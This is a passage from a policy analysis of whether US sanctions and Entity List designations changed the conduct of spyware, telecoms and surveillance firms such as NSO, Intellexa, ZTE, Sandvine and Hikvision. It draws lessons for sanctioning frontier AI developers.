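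Hamilton also permanently barred NSO from targeting WhatsApp and its users. NSO had told the court that such an order could "force NSO out of business", according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. As the defendant, NSO had a reason to exaggerate, and it was still operating a year later. In December 2025 Hamilton refused to suspend the order during NSO's appeal, as The Record reported in *Judge rules that NSO cannot continue to install spyware via WhatsApp*. The appeal also challenges the finding of liability and the damages, according to the Knight Institute's *WhatsApp v. NSO Group* (2026).

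Unlike the listing, the injunction specifies exactly what NSO must stop doing, but proving a breach was still difficult. In June 2026 Meta accused NSO of new attempts to trick WhatsApp users into opening malicious links, according to The Straits Times' *Meta takes legal action against Israeli spyware firm NSO* (2026). As evidence, a Meta investigator had found 23 accounts with technical signs that Meta associated with NSO's testing. WhatsApp withheld details of how he found them, because publishing its methods would help spyware makers avoid detection. In October Hamilton refused to hold NSO in contempt, saying that WhatsApp had taken "a calculated risk" by limiting its evidence, as Smalley reported in *Judge denies WhatsApp’s bid to hold spyware maker in contempt* (2026).

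If a government learned of an unsafe AI training run through secret intelligence, it could face the same choice between proving its case and protecting its methods. It could avoid that choice by using the Entity List, which has a low standard of evidence.

### Whether NSO changed its conduct

NSO says it has a strong human rights compliance programme and ends contracts when it learns of abuse (Panagiotopoulos, 2026, *Will NSO’s US Lobbying Pay Off Under Trump?*). But Pegasus infections continued after the listing. Citizen Lab, a University of Toronto research group that examines phones for spyware, found that someone had used Pegasus to hack the Greek politician Stelios Kouloglou at least three times between October 2022 and March 2023. Kouloglou was then a member of the European Parliament and sat on its committee investigating Pegasus and similar tools (Satter, 2026, *Researchers say EU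 lawmaker who investigated surveillance was hacked by Israeli spyware*).

In September 2023 Citizen Lab also reported finding Pegasus on the phone of an employee of a Washington-based civil society organisation. Amnesty International found that two Serbian journalists had received links to Pegasus in February 2025, more than three years after the listing.

A customer carries out each infection and may have signed its contract before November 2021. How much an infection counts against NSO depends on how much control the company keeps after a sale. NSO has long said that only its clients operate Pegasus and its employees cannot see what the system collects. According to Panagiotopoulos, documents from the WhatsApp case suggest that NSO itself operated the spyware. Amnesty, which analysed internal NSO documents, says the company runs the delivery infrastructure and monitors customers' systems.

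In December 2026 the Polish prime minister, Donald Tusk, alleged that NSO "had full access" to information that a previous government had gathered on him and others. Starks (2026), in *Polish prime minister Donald Tusk alleges NSO Group access to eavesdropping*, notes that NSO did not respond to requests for comment. Tusk's allegation alone is weak evidence, since he was attacking political opponents. But if NSO runs even the part of the system that Amnesty describes, it can cut off an abusive customer, and the listing gave it a reason to do so.

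It is unclear whether NSO now does this more often. Hills reports in *NSO Group’s 2025 Transparency Report Draws Criticism* that the company's 2025 report omitted the number of customers it had rejected or cut off for abuse, which earlier editions had included. Researchers' cases show that abuse continued against the same kinds of people whose targeting had led to the listing, but they cannot show whether it became rarer, because researchers find infections only on the phones they examine.

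The listing may have had little effect on NSO's conduct because the Commerce Department did not say what the company would have to do to be removed. The department condemned NSO's sales in general terms, but did not publish a list of customers to drop or propose that outsiders inspect the system. NSO responded in 2021 that it had already ended contracts with several agencies that misused its products. If so, ending those contracts had not kept it off the list, and it had no obvious way to tell how much more would have been enough.

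### Lobbying and new owners

NSO has tried hard to get off the list by other means. According to Panagiotopoulos, it spent at least $7.6 million on lobbying fees between 2020 and 2024, which is more than the final judgment in the WhatsApp case. It tried to meet President Biden's national security adviser and to have the Israeli prime minister raise the listing with Biden in July 2022. After the Hamas attack of October 2023, its lawyers wrote to the State Department, arguing that Israel's security situation made NSO's technology urgent. In 2025 its lobbyists sought a meeting with National Security Council officials, who turned them away.

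Lobbying is a rational strategy for a firm that thinks officials will decide on political grounds. It costs NSO a small fraction of its research budget, while dropping customers could cost it much of its revenue. The strategy had not worked by mid-2026, which makes the threat of listing more credible to other firms. The threat would become less credible if a future administration delisted NSO without evidence of reform.

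In 2025 a group of investors led by the Hollywood producer Robert Simonds bought NSO for an undisclosed price, according to TechSpot. The new owners appointed as chairman David Friedman, formerly Donald Trump's bankruptcy lawyer and then his ambassador to Israel. CTech's *NSO appoints former U.S. ambassador David Friedman as chairman amid investor takeover* reported that the deal was expected to clear the way for NSO's removal from the list. On his first day, Friedman promised to work for this, according to Kahana (2025), in *Ex-US ambassador targets Biden blacklist in first day as NSO president*. The company's chief executive and a former majority owner have since left, so NSO can present itself as under new management.

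Citizen Lab researcher John Scott-Railton says in the lab's *John Scott-Railton on New NSO Group Ownership* (2025) that the plan to sell Pegasus to American police forces creates an "unbearable temptation for abuse". His objection would apply whoever owned NSO Group, because the danger he describes comes from the product and the people who would use it.

American ownership might also offer a way around the listing, because the Entity List covers only foreign parties, but Candiru's experience suggests that a purchase is not enough. The company renamed itself Saito Tech, and the American firm Integrity Partners bought it in April 2025 for $30 million. Israeli media said the purpose was to bypass US sanctions. *How Little We Know About Spyware Makers' Government Ties* (Panagiotopoulos, 2026) reports that the company was still on the list a year later.

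Having American shareholders does not make an Israeli company American, so the owners could escape the list without the government's consent only by moving the business into an American company. That would bring it more firmly within reach of American courts. NSO was still on the list in June 2026 and does not appear to have been removed by early December.

### Intellexa's companies and the sanctions on them

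Unlike NSO, a single business with a known headquarters, Intellexa is a name for a group of firms with overlapping owners. *Markets Matter*, a study by the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab), distinguishes the Intellexa Group, which develops and sells Predator, from a wider alliance that also includes the French firm Nexa and its affiliates. Neither the group nor the alliance was a registered company in any country DFRLab examined. The group's founder, Tal Dilian, ran the surveillance company WiSpear alongside Intellexa S.A. in Greece. Customers in Egypt, Saudi Arabia, Vietnam and elsewhere reportedly bought the group's spyware, and users of Predator targeted American officials and journalists.

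The group was already spread over several countries when the United States acted against it. Dilian based his business in Cyprus until police there investigated a van full of phone-hacking equipment that he had shown to a journalist in 2019. He then moved much of the work to Greece. A Cypriot court later fined WiSpear, but prosecutors dropped the charges against Dilian.

The Commerce Department put four of the group's companies on the Entity List in July 2023. In March 2024 the Treasury imposed blocking sanctions on Dilian, five companies, and Sara Hamou, a specialist in offshore companies who had worked for the group. According to DFRLab, this was the first time the United States had used such sanctions against a spyware vendor. In September 2024 the Treasury added five more people and a sixth company.

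| Company | Based in | Role, according to the Treasury | Entity List | Blocking sanctions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intellexa S.A. | Greece | Developed software and exported surveillance tools | July 2023 | March 2024 |
| Intellexa Limited | Ireland | Resold technology and held assets | July 2023 | March 2024 |
| Cytrox AD | North Macedonia | Developed Predator | July 2023 | March 2024 |
| Cytrox Holdings | Hungary | Developed Predator at an earlier stage | July 2023 | March 2024 |
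| Thalestris Limited | Ireland | Held distribution rights and processed payments | No | March 2024 |
| Aliada Group | British Virgin Islands | Enabled tens of millions of dollars of transactions | No | September 2024 |

The first round of measures did not cover the two companies through which much of the money passed. A listing did not extend to affiliates, so Thalestris could keep trading even though it owned a listed firm. Blocking sanctions continue to apply to owners when they move to a new company, which matters when they can replace a company in a few weeks.

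Security researchers estimate how widely governments use Predator by tracking the servers that deliver it and collect the stolen data. Recorded Future, a cybersecurity company, identified likely customers in at least 11 countries shortly before the March 2024 sanctions and saw a clear drop in activity afterward. By September 2024 new servers had appeared, with an extra layer to hide the customers behind them, and in June 2025 Recorded Future reported a previously unknown customer in Mozambique. Amnesty found that a human rights lawyer in Pakistan received a Predator link in the summer of 2025. In December 2025, Google's researchers reported that Intellexa was still exploiting newly discovered flaws in phones and browsers.

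The sanctions probably disrupted Predator for some months. They may not have been the only cause, because journalists and Amnesty had published a large investigation of the group in October 2023 and customers had reason to fear exposure. The drop may also look larger than it was, because customers who hide their servers better appear to have stopped until researchers find the new ones. Intellexa kept its customers and its ability to find new flaws well into 2025, despite the harshest financial sanctions that the United States commonly uses.

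### The removals of December 2025

On 30 December 2025 the Treasury lifted its sanctions on three people: Hamou, the senior executive Merom Harpaz, and Andrea Gambazzi, whom it had described as the owner of Thalestris and Intellexa Limited. Dilian stayed on the list. The Treasury's notice gave no reason, but an American official told Reuters that the three had petitioned for removal and shown they had taken steps to separate themselves from Intellexa.

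If the official was right, sanctions on individuals led three people to give up their part in a spyware business, and the government rewarded them for it. The listing of NSO had not achieved this. Such a result would support sanctioning the managers of an AI developer, who can resign more easily than their employer can change its business. But the Treasury published no evidence of the separation, and the decision angered Senate Democrats, Panagiotopoulos reports.

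Other removals that year gave critics reason for suspicion. According to REDRESS's *Human Rights and Anti-Corruption Sanctions Mid-Year Update* (2026), the Trump administration was lifting sanctions imposed for human rights abuse and corruption at an unusually high rate, without substantive explanations. The Intellexa sanctions belonged to a separate programme, but a spyware executive might reasonably conclude from the pattern that a good lawyer and a change of president do more than reform to get sanctions lifted.

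Criminal courts can reach the same people. In February 2026 an Athens court convicted Dilian, Hamou and two others of misdemeanours over the use of Predator in Greece, and suspended their prison sentences while they appealed. The charges concerned events years before the Treasury's decision, so the verdict is consistent with the claim that Hamou had since left the group, though leaving did not end her legal risk.

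### Other vendors and investors

The case for deterrence starts with NSO's lenders, whose loan lost nearly a third of its face value. That loss gave other investors reason to take note. In May 2024 the American investment firm Paladin Capital, which had once backed a maker of hacking tools, organised a pledge not to invest in harmful spyware, and eight other funds signed it. Aaron Cooper, who had worked on spyware policy in the Biden White House, told The Record that private equity might turn away from the industry if the WhatsApp damages hurt NSO enough. He said this before Hamilton cut the award.

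Other investors did the opposite. In December 2024, seven months after the pledge, the American private equity firm AE Industrial Partners bought the Israeli spyware maker Paragon, and American buyers took over Candiru and NSO the next year. A 2025 update of the Atlantic Council's research on the spyware market counted 31 American investors, including 20 it had not identified before. Some of those 20 may have invested before the listings and been missed earlier, but the total is hard to reconcile with a general withdrawal of American money.

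The listings may instead have lowered the price investors were willing to pay. Israeli media put the price of Candiru, which was listed, at $30 million, and that of Paragon, which was not on any list, at $500 million or more. The two companies differ in too many ways to attribute the whole gap to the listing, but a founder who hopes to sell a company would still see a reason to stay off the list.

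Paragon is the vendor whose behavior sanctions most plausibly improved. It advertised itself as an ethical supplier and paid Washington lobbyists at least $380,000 between 2023 and 2025. According to one trade publication, it aimed to stay in the American government's "good graces". After a scandal broke in Italy in early 2025 over the use of its spyware against journalists and activists, Paragon ended its contracts with Italian customers. Fear of a listing may have contributed to that decision.

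The US listing of NSO explains Paragon's founding strategy less well, because Panagiotopoulos notes that Paragon had hired a well-connected Washington consultancy to advise on its ethical commitments in 2019, two years before the listing. The prospect of American customers was probably a stronger influence. Paragon signed a $2 million contract with US Immigration and Customs Enforcement in 2024, and the agency reactivated it in 2025, after the Italian scandal. Vendors could conclude from this that good relations with Washington bring business, but not that they will lose it if a customer abuses their spyware.

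NSO's troubles did not reduce demand for spyware, and other suppliers could meet it. NSO's chief executive said in a 2024 deposition that he believed competitors had developed capabilities like those at issue in the WhatsApp case, according to Courthouse News. Governments already had an alternative in 2021, when Citizen Lab found both Pegasus and Predator on the phone of one exiled Egyptian politician. James Lewis, a cybersecurity expert who had met NSO's representatives, told The Record that if such companies close, "the talent will go elsewhere and build the same products".

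DFRLab concludes that governments should act against the wider network of investors, suppliers and individuals, because vendors can change their names and move. The Intellexa sanctions covered managers and holding companies, but not the researchers who find flaws in phones or the brokers who sell those flaws, and any new vendor could hire the same people. Nexa, the French partner, changed its name to RB 42 and says it sold its activities to another French company. It denies having designed or sold spyware.

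The listing clearly hurt NSO and probably lowered the value of any company at risk of being listed. It may have made some vendors more careful about their customers, especially where American officials were among the likely victims. There is much weaker evidence that it reduced the total amount of abuse. Sandvine, a surveillance equipment maker, reformed to get off the Entity List, but neither NSO nor Intellexa gave up its main product.

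Replacing a frontier AI developer would be harder than replacing NSO. A new spyware vendor needs a skilled team, software flaws to exploit and ordinary computers, whereas a new AI developer would need enough advanced chips to train a leading model. Sanctions on one AI company might therefore leave fewer substitutes, unless the company had already published its model's weights or could move its computing to a country that did not enforce the sanctions.

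## Two firms that changed to have restrictions lifted: ZTE and Sandvine

NSO spent years trying to get off the Entity List without giving up its main business. Two other companies, ZTE and Sandvine, gave the US government much of what it wanted, and it lifted its restrictions on them within months. ZTE is a Chinese maker of phones and telecoms equipment, and Sandvine was a Canadian maker of equipment for inspecting internet traffic. Their cases are the best evidence that cutting off a firm can change its conduct. However, ZTE had already faked one reform while under threat of an export ban, and most of the evidence that Sandvine kept its promises comes from the company itself.

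### ZTE's first, false reform

Between January 2010 and January 2016, ZTE shipped about $32 million of American goods to Iran without licences, as parts of much larger telecoms projects. The U.S. Department of Justice's *ZTE Corporation Agrees to Plead Guilty and Pay Over $430.4 Million* describes how ZTE hid the trade behind front companies. ZTE paused the sales after Reuters exposed them in March 2012, then resumed them during the American investigation. About 13 employees were assigned to delete records of the new sales from its databases to hide them from ZTE's own lawyers and accountants.

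Losing its suppliers seems to have influenced ZTE more than the investigation did. In March 2016 the Commerce Department ordered US components cut off, which prompted the company to come forward and negotiate, according to the Benton Institute's *ZTE to Pay $892 Million to U.S., Plead Guilty*. ZTE began correcting its false statements that April. In March 2017 it pleaded guilty to conspiracy, obstruction of justice and making a false statement, and agreed to pay $892 million. Commerce could impose a further $300 million penalty and a seven-year export ban if ZTE broke the terms.

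ZTE was already breaking the terms of its settlement. It had told the government in two letters that it had disciplined, or soon would discipline, 39 employees involved in its export violations. After officials asked for details in February 2018, ZTE admitted that it had not sent the promised reprimands and that all but one of those employees had received their 2016 bonuses, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Order Activating Suspended Denial Order Relating to Zhongxing Telecommunications Equipment Corporation*.

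In its defence, ZTE asked why it would risk a ban that would "effectively destroy the Company" to spare some employees a letter and part of a bonus. BIS treated this as a delaying tactic, but it is a good question. Suppose sparing those employees was worth $3 million to ZTE. A 1 percent chance of paying the $300 million would have cancelled that benefit, even before counting the ban. So ZTE's managers either thought officials would almost certainly never check, or were protecting their colleagues at the company's expense. Similarly, an AI developer's promise to test its models could fail if nobody checks the tests or if the managers responsible for them care more about the release date.

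### The ban and the second settlement

BIS activated the ban on 15 April 2018. According to the law firm Foley Hoag, it barred anyone in the world from supplying ZTE with American parts or technology, and nobody could apply for a licence. This made the ban stricter than an Entity List entry with a presumption of denial. American companies supplied an estimated 25 to 30 percent of the components in ZTE's products, including the Qualcomm chips in its smartphones, according to JD Supra. On 9 May, ZTE told investors that its "major operating activities" had ceased (Meyer, 2018, *One of the World’s Biggest Phone Firms Is Stopping Operations*).

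In June ZTE accepted a second settlement, much more intrusive than the first.

| | March 2017 | June 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Payment | $892 million | $1 billion |
| Money at risk for new violations | $300 million, suspended | $400 million, paid into escrow |
| Export ban held in reserve | 7 years | 10 years |
| Personnel | ZTE promised to discipline employees | ZTE had to replace its whole board and senior leadership |
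| Oversight | Independent monitor for three years, plus audit reports | Compliance team chosen by Commerce and placed inside ZTE |

The Benton Institute's *Commerce Sec Ross Announces $1.4 Billion ZTE Settlement* gives the terms on the board and the ten-year ban. According to National Review, ZTE paid for the compliance team, which reported to the new chairman. Commerce lifted the ban in July, shortly after ZTE deposited the escrow money (U.S. Department of Commerce, *Commerce Department Lifts Ban After ZTE Deposits Final Tranche*, 2018). In August, Commerce chose Roscoe Howard, an American lawyer, to lead the oversight.

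The second settlement relied much less on ZTE's word. ZTE had made some effort to comply under the first. According to TelecomTV, the company said it had spent over $50 million on export compliance in 2017 and given its monitor more than 132,000 pages of documents. But it had also sent false letters about its compliance.

ZTE's later record is mixed. In March 2022 the Texas judge supervising its criminal probation found that ZTE had violated the terms, in connection with an alleged visa fraud scheme involving a former research director. He let the probation end without a further penalty, and Commerce had not reactivated the ban by then. Because the violation concerned visas, it is weak evidence of whether ZTE had stopped breaking export law.

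### Whether ZTE's release was a political bargain

Critics could argue that diplomacy saved ZTE and that the settlement was for show. President Trump, who was negotiating with China over trade, had publicly vowed to save the company weeks before the deal. BIS had just refused ZTE more time to investigate itself, and the ban it had meant to last seven years ended after about three months.

Trump's intervention probably explains why the United States offered a way out so soon, but not why ZTE accepted such harsh terms. A company that expected a free rescue would have had little reason to pay another $1 billion, replace its board and let Commerce place its own people inside the company. ZTE accepted because it could not operate without American parts. It had also come forward in 2016, under a different president and with no sign of a similar rescue. That earlier episode is better evidence of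 coercion, although the reform it produced was partly fake.

The bargain did more damage to deterrence, because another company that matters to Beijing could now hope for a similar rescue and would fear a ban less. A rescue that shortened the ban would not reduce the company's expected loss in proportion, since ZTE suffered most of the harm in the first few weeks. But a company that expects its government to intervene may still wait for help rather than give up a profitable project.

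### Sandvine's listing and its promises

Sandvine's case raises fewer doubts about the role of diplomacy. Its equipment examines internet traffic as it passes through a network, a technique called deep packet inspection. Telecoms operators use this to stop spam and viruses, but a government can also use it to block websites and monitor people. Commerce put Sandvine on the Entity List in February 2024 for providing "mass web-monitoring and censorship" technology to the Egyptian government. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Removes Sandvine from Entity List Following Significant Corporate Reforms* (2024), the products had also enabled the misuse of commercial spyware. As with NSO, the main charge was about how customers used the product.

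By late April, Dell, Intel, Microsoft, Zoom and Salesforce had stopped doing business with Sandvine, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *USA* (2024), which reproduces a Bloomberg report. Sandvine used Dell and Intel components in many of its products, and its sales team planned deals on Salesforce.

Sandvine hired the law firm Paul, Weiss to identify changes it could make and to argue its case to officials. In September it announced commitments it had worked out in consultation with the Commerce and State departments. The main one was to leave every country that the Economist Intelligence Unit's Democracy Index classed as non-democratic, along with others where Sandvine judged the threat to digital rights too high. The company, now called AppLogic Networks, said at the time that it had already left 32 countries and would leave 24 more. It would stop serving the Egyptian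 government by 31 March 2025 and its other customers in those countries by the end of that year.

Sandvine's lenders had also taken over the company that summer from the American private equity firm Francisco Partners, according to Bloomberg's *Sandvine to Exit Dozens of Countries, Replace CEO in Revamp* (2024). The new owners appointed a new board, with a subcommittee on human rights, and the chief executive agreed to step down. Sandvine promised 1 percent of future profits to groups that protect internet freedom.

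Commerce announced Sandvine's removal from the list on 21 October 2024, eight months after listing the company. A Commerce official, Matthew Borman, called it "a clear example" of how the list could shape corporate behavior. But Sandvine had not yet left Egypt, the country at the center of the case. In *Proceed with caution*, the digital rights group Access Now welcomed the reforms but worried about setting a precedent for removing companies too early.

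Removing Sandvine from the list early gave up some leverage, though the committee could still relist it. Waiting was also risky, because the company was running out of money. It obtained protection from its creditors on 7 November and expected its revenue to fall by half from 2023 (McIntyre, 2024, *Sandvine files for bankruptcy protection after U.S. blacklist sinks revenue*). If Sandvine had gone bankrupt, it could not have kept its promises, and its customers would still have had its equipment.

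### Whether Sandvine kept its promises

The company says it kept its main promises. AppLogic Networks (2026) told Access Now that Sandvine had dropped its Egyptian government customers by the March 2025 deadline and had left "over 20 non-democracies" by the end of the year. Sandvine had promised to leave 24 countries, so it is unclear whether it left them all. The company also said it had turned down some sales on human rights grounds, made its first donation, and helped Sandvine report periodically to the US government.

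Eleven rights groups and news outlets had asked for proof eight days earlier, in CPJ's *Addressing human rights abuses and attacks on press freedom* (2026). They wrote that Egypt was still blocking at least 630 websites and asked what had happened to the equipment left there. The blocking alone does not show that Sandvine broke its word, since Egypt could be using another supplier's technology. AppLogic answered that neither it nor Sandvine did business or owned any hardware in Egypt. But an Egyptian operator could own the equipment and keep running it after Sandvine's support ended.

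Something similar seems to have happened in Pakistan. Sandvine left in 2023, before its listing, and the Chinese company Geedge Networks then supplied new technology for the national firewall, according to Amnesty International USA. Geedge apparently used Sandvine's existing installations. The listing may therefore have changed Sandvine's conduct much more than it reduced censorship. The Pakistani exit also shows that Sandvine had begun leaving some troublesome markets on its own, so not all 32 of the early departures can be attributed to the listing.

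### Why compliance paid, and whether it would pay an AI developer

Sandvine earned about 45 percent of its 2023 revenue in the countries it had left or was leaving (Kovacevic, 2024, *Sandvine Corporation et al., CCAA*). Assuming removal from the list was certain, complying made financial sense only if staying listed would have cost Sandvine more than leaving those countries. That is plausible, because the company built American components into its products.

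Both firms needed a steady supply of parts. ZTE could not keep making phones without new shipments of chips. A frontier AI developer also depends on American chips, but it can use the ones it already owns for years. A listing would delay its next large training run without stopping the current one, and the developer would have time to find smugglers or other suppliers. It would face something like ZTE's four-week collapse only if it rented most of its computing from companies that the United States could order to cut it off.

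Both firms could also meet the demand and stay in business. ZTE could sell phones without shipping to Iran, and Sandvine could sell the same kind of software to operators in democracies. This would have been harder for NSO, because its whole business is breaking into phones for governments. An AI developer could likewise stay in business if it were required to let outsiders test a model before release, but its compliance would be hard to verify. Officials caught ZTE by asking for letters and bonus records, whereas judging whether a laboratory had tested its model honestly would take technical experts with access to the model. ZTE's embedded compliance team is a precedent for such access, but Beijing would probably be much less willing to let American inspectors into a leading AI laboratory.

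Both firms also had financial reasons to comply. Sandvine's lenders had lent it hundreds of millions of dollars and could hope to recover much of it only if the company could buy parts and keep its Western customers. ZTE was the fourth-largest seller of smartphones in the United States. An AI developer with foreign investors and paying customers abroad would feel similar pressure, but one whose investors and customers were mostly Chinese would feel less. State backing does not necessarily prevent compliance, however. ZTE is partly state-owned, and it gave in because the Chinese government could not replace the American chips.

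Finally, both companies could see how to get the restrictions lifted. ZTE had a written settlement and a sum to deposit, while Sandvine had months of talks with the departments that would decide. No foreign AI developer has a comparable way to get restrictions lifted by improving safety. The government could create one by stating in the listing which tests and safeguards would lead to removal, but any department on the committee could still block the removal by voting no. Sandvine's lawyers called its removal an "extremely rare step". A Chinese developer listed for unsafe work would have to persuade the Defense Department, among others, to restore its access to advanced chips, and better safeguards would not resolve the objection that the Chinese army might use its models.

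## Chinese surveillance firms listed in 2019: Hikvision, SenseTime and Megvii

ZTE and Sandvine gave in because they needed American parts and Western customers. Hikvision, SenseTime and Megvii had a more protective customer, the Chinese government. In October 2019 the United States added the three companies to its Entity List for helping to monitor Uyghurs and other Muslims in Xinjiang, a region in north-western China. Hikvision calls itself the world's biggest maker of video surveillance equipment. SenseTime and Megvii are AI firms that became known for face recognition.

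A listed company may earn less, become less capable, or stop the conduct that led to its listing, and any of these can happen without the others. A firm can lose foreign sales and still build better products for the police at home, or drop a notorious contract while its profits grow. Firms fear losing earnings and capability, so those losses matter for deterrence, but the people under surveillance benefit only if the conduct stops.

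### The listing and the investment bans

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addition of Certain Entities to the Entity List* (2019) covers 28 Chinese organisations: 20 police bodies and eight companies. The Commerce Department said they were implicated in a campaign of repression, mass arbitrary detention and high-technology surveillance, which the companies were enabling. Besides Hikvision, SenseTime and Megvii, the companies included the camera maker Dahua and the voice-recognition firm iFlytek. Licence applications faced a presumption of denial for all items subject to US export rules except a few, such as medical products.

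Commerce described the conduct of all 28 in the same few sentences. It did not identify which contracts or products led to each company's listing, or say how a company could get off the list. The commerce secretary, Wilbur Ross, said the action would ensure that American technologies "are not used to repress defenseless minority populations", according to Radio Free Asia's *US Blacklists 28 Chinese Entities Citing Rights Abuses in Xinjiang*. Ross was describing constraint rather than coercion, because a company could satisfy that aim by buying its chips elsewhere and keeping every police contract.

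Investment restrictions followed in November 2020, when President Trump barred Americans from buying securities of companies the government had linked to China's military, including Hikvision. President Biden replaced Trump's order in June 2021 with one that also covered surveillance technology, and the Treasury added SenseTime and Megvii to its list of restricted companies that December.

### Revenue and capital

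Hikvision's annual revenue rose from about 50 billion yuan in 2018 to about 92 billion in 2024, but its average growth slowed from about 25 percent a year in the three years to 2018 to about 11 percent in the six years after. The listing is only one possible cause of the slowdown. The US communications regulator also stopped approving new Hikvision equipment in November 2022, Chinese local governments ran short of money, and companies of that size rarely keep growing by 25 percent a year. Losing American shareholders probably mattered less to Hikvision than to most firms, since five state-owned corporations held over 40 percent of its shares, according to the Uyghur Human Rights Project's *Surveillance Tech Series*.

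WorldECR (2019) relayed a report that the Massachusetts Institute of Technology was reviewing a joint project with SenseTime, an early consequence of the listing. The Treasury's ban posed a larger threat in December 2021, when it interrupted the company's initial public offering in Hong Kong. SenseTime postponed the offering, excluded American investors and began trading on 30 December, about two weeks late. It raised about $740 million, close to its original target, and Chinese state-backed funds were among the main buyers. The ban therefore delayed SenseTime's access to capital but barely reduced it.

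SenseTime has since moved into generative AI, which brought in more than 60 percent of its revenue in 2024. The generative AI boom and weak demand for city surveillance systems explain this move at least as well as the listing does.

Megvii tried twice to go public and failed. It applied in Hong Kong in August 2019, weeks before the United States added it to the Entity List, and let the application lapse. It then applied in Shanghai in 2021 and withdrew in November 2024. The Entity List decision may have contributed to the failure in Hong Kong. It explains the Shanghai withdrawal less well, because Megvii did not need American investors there and Chinese regulators had become stricter about public offerings in general.

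These histories cannot show how the companies would have done without the listing. To estimate that, researchers have to compare listed firms with similar unlisted ones. *Effects of U.S. Export Controls on Chinese Firms* (Albertson, Howard and Sarzosa, 2026) does this for financial results, and *Securing Technological Leadership* (Crosignani, Han and colleagues, 2024), a Federal Reserve Bank of New York study, does it for suppliers. *Technological Decoupling* (Cao, de Nicola and colleagues, 2024), a World Bank paper, compares patents, and *Technology Sanction and Firm R&D* (Hayakawa and Yang, 2025) compares research spending.

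| Study | Firms on US lists | Comparison firms | Change attributed to listing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Albertson and colleagues | 149 Chinese firms, with data from 2012 to 2024 | Unlisted firms with similar characteristics beforehand | Revenue −58%, assets −36%, employees −33%; no significant change in solvency |
| Crosignani and colleagues | Chinese firms on any of three Commerce lists | Unlisted Chinese firms that also bought from US suppliers | Fewer US suppliers, more Chinese ones; total unchanged |
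| Cao and colleagues | Firms added to the Entity List from 2013 to 2019 | Firms in the same sector with similar patent histories | Patents −9.9%, or −14.0% after adjusting for quality |
| Hayakawa and Yang | Publicly traded firms added from 2018 to 2022 | Publicly traded firms with similar productivity, ownership and subsidies | Research spending unchanged, assets about −6%, state subsidies about +23% |

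Albertson and colleagues found that listed firms' revenue was 35 percent lower after one year and 82 percent lower after five, although the five-year figure comes only from firms listed before 2020. This is evidence against the idea that firms steadily adapt until a listing hardly matters. If the losses do keep growing, removal from the list could still be worth a lot to a firm years after its listing.

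However, the average firm in that sample had about 640 employees before its listing, while Hikvision had more than 34,000 in 2019. Larger firms seem to suffer much less. Hayakawa and Yang studied companies on the Shanghai and Shenzhen stock exchanges and found no significant fall in income in the first year. They did find a 6 percent fall in assets, but it disappeared when they used another method. A leading AI laboratory may have few employees, but its access to investors and officials is probably closer to Hikvision's than to that of an obscure parts supplier.

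The 58 percent figure could be wrong in either direction. Albertson and colleagues included only firms that had reported at least three years of results after their listing, so they missed any that closed quickly. That exclusion also makes the solvency of the included firms less informative. On the other hand, they could not see whether listed firms had moved business into new companies, in which case some of the missing revenue was not lost.

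### Chips, suppliers and research

The listing did not quickly remove American components from the products that had prompted it. The China Project's *Hikvision still sells Uyghur-tracking surveillance cameras, and they use NVIDIA chips* reports that Hikvision cameras on sale after the listing contained chips from the American company Nvidia. Hikvision might have bought the chips before the listing or through a reseller.

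More generally, listed firms lost American suppliers and replaced them fairly quickly. In the three years after a listing, the firms that Crosignani and colleagues studied ended at least 70 percent more relationships with American suppliers than comparable firms did. They also formed 49 to 60 percent more new relationships with Chinese suppliers, and their total number of suppliers did not change significantly. But the number of suppliers can stay the same even if a firm's new chips are slower and more expensive than its old ones.

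Patents are a more direct measure of what a firm can do, though still a rough one. In the study by Cao and colleagues, the fall in patents came entirely from firms that had worked with inventors in the United States. Firms without such partners filed more patents after their listing, if anything. Patenting also fell less at firms with the most valuable patents in their industry. This suggests that a listing does the most harm to firms that work with American researchers and still have much to learn from them. The threat would then be weakest against a laboratory that has already caught up or doesn't work with American researchers.

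Other researchers report that listing made Chinese firms more innovative. Anwar, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Export controls and innovation performance*, concluded that export controls stimulate innovation. Zhang, Lee and Lou (2025), in *The Impact of U.S. Entity List on Enterprise Innovation in China*, found increases in patent applications and research input at publicly traded firms between 2017 and 2022. According to *U.S.–China trade conflicts and R&D investment*, research intensity rose 16.58 percent in the year after a listing.

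Hayakawa and Yang think such increases in research intensity may not reflect more research. Researchers often measure intensity as research spending divided by total assets, so it rises when a firm's assets shrink and its research spending stays the same. For example, if a firm spends 10 on research and its assets fall from 100 to 94, its intensity rises from 10 percent to about 10.6 percent. That is a relative increase of about 6 percent, so a fall in assets of the size Hayakawa and Yang found would account for well under half of an increase of 16.58 percent.

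The disagreement over patents is harder to resolve. Cao and colleagues studied earlier listings and a wider range of firms than Zhang, Lee and Lou did. Government support for listed firms may have grown between the two periods, and firms under political pressure to show progress may file more patents of lower value. Cao and colleagues found a larger fall in patents when they adjusted for how often later patents cited each one. Their finding is therefore the better evidence about capability, but it covers few of the AI companies the United States has listed since 2019.

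### The self-reliance argument

Critics of the Entity List argue that it protects the firms it is supposed to hurt. The Chinese state buys their products and makes up some of their losses, while domestic suppliers gain customers who used to buy from American companies. The United States then has less to withhold from the next company it wants to influence.

Some of the evidence supports this argument. The 23 percent rise in subsidies that Hayakawa and Yang found was concentrated in firms facing a presumption of denial, while firms under milder case-by-case review built up inventories instead. Investors seem to have expected domestic suppliers to benefit. *Export Restrictions and the Ripple Effect*, a 2025 conference poster, reports that when the United States listed a Chinese firm, its Chinese suppliers' shares gained 3.48 percent relative to the market and its American suppliers' shares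 lost 2.93 percent. Among the Chinese suppliers, state-owned firms led the innovation that followed.

A 2007 US restriction on exports to China of certain goods with military uses appears to have had a similar effect. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) compared firms that had imported these goods with firms that had imported goods just outside the rule. The affected firms raised their research spending by 49.1 percent and their patenting by 41.3 percent, and much of the new work was unrelated to replacing the restricted goods. The rule covered products rather than named firms, so a company could not escape it by behaving better. The study therefore shows how firms respond to losing supplies, but not whether they respond to a threat.

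Defenders of the controls can reply that the substitutes arrived late, cost more or worked less well. Yu, Wang and Zhang found in *Research on the Influence of Export Control on Chinese Enterprise Innovation* that controls harmed innovation in the short run, partly by lowering the quality of imported products, and pushed firms to do more of their own research only in the long run. Cao and colleagues found that patenting also fell in fields that built on the sanctioned technologies, but rose modestly in fields that supplied them. Hayakawa and Yang found that subsidies increased only in the first year, and they doubt that Beijing can afford to keep compensating a growing number of listed firms.

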